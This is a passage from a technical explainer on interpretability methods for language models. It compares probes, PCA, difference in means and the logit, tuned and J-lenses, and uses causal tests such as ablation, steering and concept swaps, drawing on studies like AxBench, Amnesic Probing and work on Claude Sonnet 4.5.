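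Logistic regression was nine percentage points more accurate on web tokens than difference in means, although their directions are less than 8 degrees apart. A small angle can matter if it tilts a direction towards an axis with large variance. In the toy example, tilting the language direction (0, 0, 1) towards page layout by 12 degrees lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.98. Something similar may explain part of the gap in GPT-2. Cosine similarity doesn't account for how the activations vary along the two directions, so it can't show that two probes will classify texts alike.

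The negation test takes a direction from an early layer and applies it unchanged at later layers. Tigges and colleagues liken this to the logit lens, which applies weights from the last layer at earlier ones. The fact that the test works at all on GPT-2 is further evidence that directions in this model keep much of their meaning between layers.

The three directions also had similar effects when used to change a model's output. In Pythia-1.4B, Tigges and colleagues replaced an activation's value along each direction with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment. On the template reviews, this reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer in 86% of cases with logistic regression, 82% with difference in means and 73% with PCA. On real film reviews, the figures fell to 17%, 17% and 12%. A direction they trained specifically to reverse the answer did so in 53.5%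 of cases on the same reviews. So the agreement between the simpler methods didn't mean that any of them had found the best direction for changing the output.

Strong agreement also means less when there are few vectors to analyse. *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how emotional framing affects small language models, computed one direction for each of seven framings, such as threat, shame and curiosity, relative to a calm prompt. The first PCA component accounted for 59.5% of the variance among the seven directions. It had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with a hand-labelled axis, defined as the average of three negative framings minus the average of two positive ones.

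Seven vectors can vary in at most six directions, and both the component and the labelled axis lie within that six-dimensional space. Random directions in such a space have an average absolute cosine of 0.34, compared with about 0.03 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. A cosine of 0.951 is still high, but "pressure" would describe the component about as well as "negative", because urgency and approval, which were not part of the labelled axis, had almost identical directions, and a clustering method grouped them with pressure, threat and shame.

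### Detecting 500 concepts

Outside controlled templates, the gap between PCA and methods that use labels can be very large. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 passages that included it, and the Gemma model under study wrote 72 that didn't. Each method used these passages to find a direction, then scored about 72 new passages. Some of the new passages were deliberately difficult because they used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about finance, such a passage might mention a river bank.

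Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC. They also steered the models by adding each direction to their activations. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 based on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The figures below are averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
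| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | Not applicable |

PCA was at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues fitted it only to passages containing the concept, so the concept hardly varied. This can't be the whole explanation for its poor performance, because fitting PCA to all the passages made no significant difference. The dataset also included an activation for every token, so the direction of greatest variance probably reflected differences between kinds of token, such as punctuation and ordinary words, rather than between passages.

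Taking differences before PCA helped only a little. The method paired activations at random, so the differences included everything that varied between two tokens. Burns and colleagues benefited from taking differences because they matched the two prompts in each pair.

The trained methods' high scores are less informative about Gemma's representations than they seem. Using only the word counts of each passage, and no activations, gave an AUROC of 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical patterns in text written by language models. A probe could also have learned to recognise the writer, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept and Gemma wrote most of those without it. The difficult passages reduce this risk because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. The benchmark is strong evidence that directions found from a few labelled examples outperform the direction of greatest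 variance, but weaker evidence that those directions represent the concepts.

Trained probes and difference in means were equally good at detection, but steering with the probes was less than half as effective as with difference in means, and slightly less effective than with PCA. This agrees with the earlier distinction between directions for reading and directions for steering.

PCA's disadvantage grew when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 passages without the concept, so that only about 1% of passages contained it, and measured how well each method could pick out that 1% with a single threshold. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, but both versions of PCA did substantially worse than on the balanced data.

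*AxBench* did not test the logit lens, and most of the benchmark's concepts have no single token for the lens to score.

### The lens and a probe on analogies

When the answer is a token, the lens and a trained probe can be tested on the same question. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on analogies in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. In a typical prompt, made-up entities form two groups with matching relations. Entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3, while entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. The prompt then gives 6 as the counterpart of 1 and asks for the counterpart of 3. The answer is 7, and Gemma-2-2B gave it a probability of 74%.

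Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer across layers. To check whether the lens was missing information in early layers, they also trained a linear probe at each layer of Gemma-2-9B to choose the correct option in analogy questions. Both the lens and the probe improved as the activations of matching entities moved closer together. They measured this closeness with Dirichlet energy, as in the experiments on words arranged in a grid. The probe's probability for the correct answer typically rose at an earlier layer than the lens's.

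Swapped axes, as in the toy example, would produce this result, because the answer would be present at the earlier layer but in a direction that W_U doesn't read. The probe could also have learned part of the task from its labels. If the activation contained the two entities but not yet the relation between them, training could give the probe weights that approximate the missing step. A control task would show how much the probe can learn this way.

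The two probabilities also depend on how many alternatives each readout covers. A probe divides its probability between the options of the question, while the lens normally divides it between all the tokens in the vocabulary. In the toy example, adding 1,000 tokens with logits of zero would lower the probability of "Paris" from 88% to 0.3%, although its logit would still exceed that of "Rome" by the same margin. The lens can therefore rank the right option above the others several layers before that option's probability visibly rises. Comparing how often each readout ranks the right option first among the question's options would remove the effect of vocabulary size.

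### Counting letters at two positions

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports a larger contrast on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answered correctly about a third of the time, which is close to chance because the correct answers were split equally among one, two and three. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1".

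Linear probes predicted letter counts far more accurately than the models did. For each letter, the researchers collected up to 1,000 words for every possible count and trained a probe at each layer to predict the count from an activation. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers in all the models. They could also recover the correct count when the model went on to give the wrong answer.

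The logit lens results were less encouraging. The researchers applied it to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and at each layer they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's eventual answer. The gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the usual answer, "1", by about 30%. The researchers conclude that the models compute the count and then suppress it.

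Some of the contrast arises because the lens results are from the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, while the 80% is from the end of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% in early layers for counts within single tokens, above 80% at the end of the word, and consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt. Some information had therefore been lost before the end of the prompt.

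The choice of prompts also guarantees part of the lens result. When the model gets a prompt wrong, its own answer must have a higher probability than the correct one at the last layer. In early layers the lens usually gives both numbers almost no probability, so the gap between them starts near zero and must grow. This would happen even if the correct count had never been readable at that position. The lens would show suppression only if the correct count ranked highly at some layer and then fell. The paper's causal tests provide some separate support for suppression, because one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer made the correct answer less likely even when the head received the right information.

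The probes also have a weakness, because they could beat guessing by using only a word's length. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, and the sampling grouped words by how many times the letter appeared without matching them for length. Length alone is unlikely to get a probe to 80% accuracy, but testing the probes on words of equal length would show how much of their accuracy depends on it. The researchers also did not use random-label control tasks, because no word appeared in both the training and test data and they considered this a sufficient safeguard against memorisation.

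### How much of an image survives in the logits

Trained probes can also take the lens's output as input, which shows how much information a list of top tokens leaves out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and asked for a one-word answer. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from three sources: the model's activations, the tuned lens's logits for the answer tokens at every layer, and the highest logits of the final output. The final logits are the same as the logit lens's output at the last layer.

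They used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, as well as photographs. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two details: the colour of the object in the question, and whether a photograph included a person when the question was about something else.

| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Person in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the best layer | 85% | 94% |
| Tuned-lens logits for two answer tokens, at every layer | 62% | 75% |
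| Top two final logits | 14% | 50% |
| Top final logits, two for each layer of the model | 85% | 73% |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% |

The probe could recover almost nothing about colour and nothing about people from the top two logits, usually those for "Yes" and "No". With roughly 70 logits, twice the number of layers in the model but a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, it recovered colour as well as it could from the activation. The toy example is a simple case of the same effect, since the logit for "le" indicates the language even though "le" never reaches the top of the list. Fedzechkina and colleagues rescaled each logit to have the same variance before fitting the probe, so logits that hardly change could contribute as much as those for "Yes" and "No".

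Colour is partly a special case because the question often names it. In the example above, a probe could get "blue" from the question without using the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties that a question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes recovered the mentioned properties more accurately. But about half as many logits as the model has layers were enough to predict the unmentioned ones with high accuracy too, such as the sphere's size when the question gave only its colour.

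The tuned lens's logits for two tokens at every layer contain as many numbers as the last set of final logits in the table, so the two can be compared fairly. The final logits did better on colour and about equally well on people. However, a linear probe may understate what the tuned lens retains. A small convolutional network, which can combine neighbouring layers non-linearly, raised accuracy from the tuned lens's logits from 75% to 90% on people, but only from 62% to 65% on colour. In a separate comparison of single layers, the tuned lens's intermediate logits were almost always worse than the final ones, whereas the activations themselves were most informative in the middle of the network.

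Background details, such as the number of other objects in a scene, took more logits to recover. Guessing that number gave an average error of 2.0 objects. A probe on the best activation reduced the error to 0.6, but a probe on the top two final logits reduced it only to 1.78. Probes on two logits per layer had an error of 1.27, and probes on 15 per layer had an error of 0.84.

Many companies let users see the top 20 logits for each response. To imitate this, Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced all the other logits with the lowest visible value. Accuracy on colour fell from 85% to at most 48%, still four times the rate for guessing. They varied the amount of training data for two details. For both, 100 queries were enough to beat guessing, and the benefit of more queries began to level off at about 5,000.

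## Whether the model uses what a readout finds

A probe can recover an object's colour from the logits of Qwen3-VL-8B, but that doesn't show that the model used the colour to answer the question. Similarly, a word at the top of a lens's list or a coordinate along a PCA direction doesn't show that the model used that information. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

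*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a direction found by the J-lens for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and set four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four. They then swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model now named the language as French, and it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

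By contrast, Sonnet 4.5 used line lengths that the J-lens didn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens's output. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't change where it broke its lines.

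### Removing, adding and exchanging

Causal tests change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the original. Ablation removes the component along a direction. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces h with

h − (v·h)v.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h + αv, where α sets the strength.

In the toy model of "Paris" and "France", the middle activation is (1, 7), the lens gives "France" a probability of 97%, and the later layers add (6, −6). Ablating the "France" direction, (0, 1), from the middle activation leaves (1, 0). The final activation is then (7, −6), and the model still answers "Paris". The lens correctly showed that the middle activation pointed towards "France", but the answer didn't depend on that component.

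The ablation raised the probability of "Paris" from 97% to 99.7%, but this change is misleading because the later layers still subtracted 6 from the second entry after the ablation had set it to zero. The resulting value, −6, may never occur on real text. Mean ablation reduces this risk by setting the score v·h to its average over a dataset instead of zero. If the second entry is 7 on every prompt, mean ablation leaves it at 7 and the output stays the same.

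Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. Adding 20 times the direction (1, 0) to (1, 7) gives (21, 7). RMSNorm turns the original into (0.2, 1.4) and the steered version into (1.34, 0.45), so any later layer that normalises its input receives a much smaller second entry, even though the researcher changed only the first. A strong enough push can therefore damage a computation unrelated to the chosen direction.

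Another weakness of steering along a row of W_U as a test is that the residual stream carries the addition to the output, so the token's logit can rise even if no later layer uses it. A more convincing test is to change one concept and check for a predicted effect on a different word in the output.

Swapping exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for the source and target concepts, and let c hold the two coefficients that best reconstruct h from them. The new activation is

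h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two coefficients. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (4.6, 0.8, 5). The coefficients are 4 and 1, because 4·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the first two entries. Exchanging them gives (3.4, 3.2, 5). Dot products would have given 4.6 and 3.4, since the two directions overlap. The third entry stays the same, so a swap disturbs less than replacing the whole activation.

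Activation patching replaces the whole activation, so it shows where information is but not which direction holds it. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt, where the lens ranked "Paris" third, and inserted it into a prompt about the Colosseum. The answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so something in that activation was enough to change it.

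If a test leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use the information. It may hold a copy at another position, or reach the answer another way, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in a game. A swap also does little if the activation contains almost none of the source concept along the chosen direction. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts produced the new country's answer in 42 of 48 trials. The same swap with number words never worked at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

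### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, ablated properties that probes detect in BERT, such as parts of speech. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a linear probe could no longer predict the property. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations.

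The repetition matters because a probe may use only part of the available information. Suppose "yes" examples have the activation (1, 1) and "no" examples have (−1, −1). Removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first entry to zero, so a probe that reads only that entry fails, but the second entry still separates the classes perfectly. Removing many directions can harm a model regardless of what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

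Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions. Researchers therefore can't use probe accuracy to rank properties by their importance to the model. Accuracy depends on how clearly the activations separate the labels, while the effect of removal depends on how later layers use that separation.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer could still recover the property non-linearly. It also removes anything that correlates with the property. Familiarity may correlate with truth, for example, and then a drop in performance wouldn't show which of the two the model used.

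### The directions the tuned lens relies on

The tuned lens has no labelled property to remove, so Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that matter most to its output. Their method, causal basis extraction, scores a direction v of length 1 by its influence,

E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))],

where f is the tuned lens and r(h, v) is the activation after mean ablation along v. An optimiser finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The result is an ordered list like PCA's, but the order reflects the effect on the lens instead of the variance.

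They then ablated each direction in the model and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to have the most effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction at this layer that strongly affected the lens's output but hardly affected the model's.

The model was more sensitive to the ablations than the lens was. Even ablating directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because the researchers ablated each direction at every position in the text. Attention can carry the changes to later positions, while the lens uses activations from only one position at a time.

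A direction can strongly influence both the lens's predictions and the model's but change them in different ways. For example, removing it might make "dog" more likely under the lens and less likely in the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore compared the changes in Pythia 160M. They replaced an activation's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text, which keeps each value within the range the model produces. They then measured how the log probabilities shifted in the lens and in the model, giving more weight to likely tokens. The shifts agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

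These tests support the lens as an approximation to the rest of the network, but they don't validate every word it displays. A direction that tracks how common each token is, like the one Cancedda found in LLaMA-2, could strongly influence both the lens's output and the model's without carrying information specific to the text.

### Swapping an unspoken step

Multi-step questions allow a more specific test, because the concept a researcher changes is not the word the model outputs. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

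They also found that, on multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the unspoken word changed the output (measured by KL divergence) about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. In all three models, swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer as predicted more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions.

The first of these results is partly expected, because the J-lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output. KL divergence also increases with any change to the output, including one that only disrupts the answer. The swaps are better evidence because a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular new answer.

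A swap could change the answer even if the model didn't use the concept. If the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", exchanging the animals would also exchange the answers directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by swapping either the unspoken concept or the answer over different ranges of layers. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

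Removing J-lens directions more broadly also harmed multi-step reasoning. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from the text.

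A direction's role can also change with depth. In one experiment, a sentence implied a concept, such as France, and the model had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction in the late middle layers made the model less likely to name the concept in both cases. Removing the direction in earlier layers left the model able to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to do so when it was supposed to name a different one. Testing at only one depth would have missed one of these effects.

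### Replicating the swaps on Qwen

Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the work, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a J-lens computed from 25 prompts.

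Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model named when asked to think of one. Tests on typing errors and translation worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. They may have failed because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

On multi-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken concept seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. The check on Sonnet 4.5 addresses this confound, but the Qwen result doesn't rule it out.

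Nanda also expects errors in J-lens directions to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating an imperfect direction removes only part of a concept, and pushing harder also pushes along the part of the direction that is wrong. In his team's experiments on tokens that appear when Qwen reads ambiguous sentences, ablation was largely ineffective, but steering away from those tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes.

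### Splitting a concept's vector

A successful swap shows that a J-lens direction can change an answer, but another direction for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting each concept's vector into a J-space part, made of J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They built the concept vectors without the J-lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts.

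When Sonnet 4.5 had to name an item it had thought of, swapping the J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variance, succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%, and swaps using pure J-lens vectors succeeded in 88%.

This test measures verbal report, which favours the J-lens because the model succeeds only if it outputs the new concept's own word. The researchers also scaled every change to the same size, so the test compares the effects of the two parts of a vector per unit of length, not their contributions to an ordinary activation. Before scaling, the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part if the two are perpendicular.

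A second experiment used multi-step questions, where the output is a different word from the concept. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting vector using 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance. A swap counted as successful if it made the new concept's answer the top output.

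| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Multi-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The remainder mattered much more on the multi-step questions than when the model had to name an item. On those questions, the J-space part still had about twice the remainder's effect, despite holding far less of the variance, so its advantage doesn't come only from scoring the concept's own name.

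The last row reports a test of whether the remainder works by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the unaltered run, and the remainder's effect mostly disappeared. They conclude that the remainder's influence passes through the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps restoring the original concept, so some of the drop may come from that competing signal rather than from blocking the new concept.

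Gurnee and colleagues found that unusually many parts of the model read J-lens vectors, and took this as evidence for a shared workspace. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors reply that we should expect the J-lens to select vectors with large internal effects, even if each vector produces its effects in a different way. They accept that the J-lens finds representations with a special role in report and reasoning, but they don't think the experiments have yet shown that these representations form a single system.

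### English words on the way to other languages

Lens readouts often contain English words when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 prompts such as a request for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the middle layers, the logit lens favoured the English word "flower", and the Chinese word overtook it only near the last layer. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages, which is a more cautious interpretation than that the model works in English and then translates.

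The readout could also look English because W_U favours English tokens. Many English words have their own row in W_U, while words in other languages are more often split into several tokens, so the lens can't display them whole. Nanda adds that words with the same meaning in different languages probably have similar rows, and that the English rows may be longer. A longer row produces more variable logits, so its token reaches the top of the list more often.

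An example with two-entry activations shows how this could happen in a model with no internal English. Suppose the first entry stands for the concept of a flower and the second for an instruction to write in Chinese. The English word's row is (3, 0) and the Chinese word's is (2, 2). When the activation is (1, 0), with only the concept present, RMSNorm turns it into (1.41, 0) and the lens gives the English word a probability of 80%. If later layers add the instruction, the activation becomes (1, 1) and the Chinese word gets 73%. The readout changes from English to Chinese even though neither entry ever represented the English word.

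Interventions can test whether the model uses the directions behind the English words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The Chinese answer therefore depended on the activation along the directions for the English words.

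The swap would also work in the two-entry example, because the English row lies exactly along the direction for the concept. The swap therefore shows that the model computes its answer using a direction that contributes to the English word's logit, but not that the direction is specific to English. In another kind of causal test, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found that steering vectors computed from English text changed output in other languages more effectively than vectors computed in those languages. This is consistent with a representation closer to English, but the English vectors might also be more accurate just because the models learned from more English text.

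Comparing English and Chinese directions for the same concept is a more direct test. Nanda's team used Chinese directions as a baseline on Qwen, whose vocabulary has many Chinese tokens. They counted both the multilingual readouts and the swaps as successful replications. Nanda thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that Claude represents concepts in English by default, though he suspects that models from Chinese developers use a mixture of Chinese and English.
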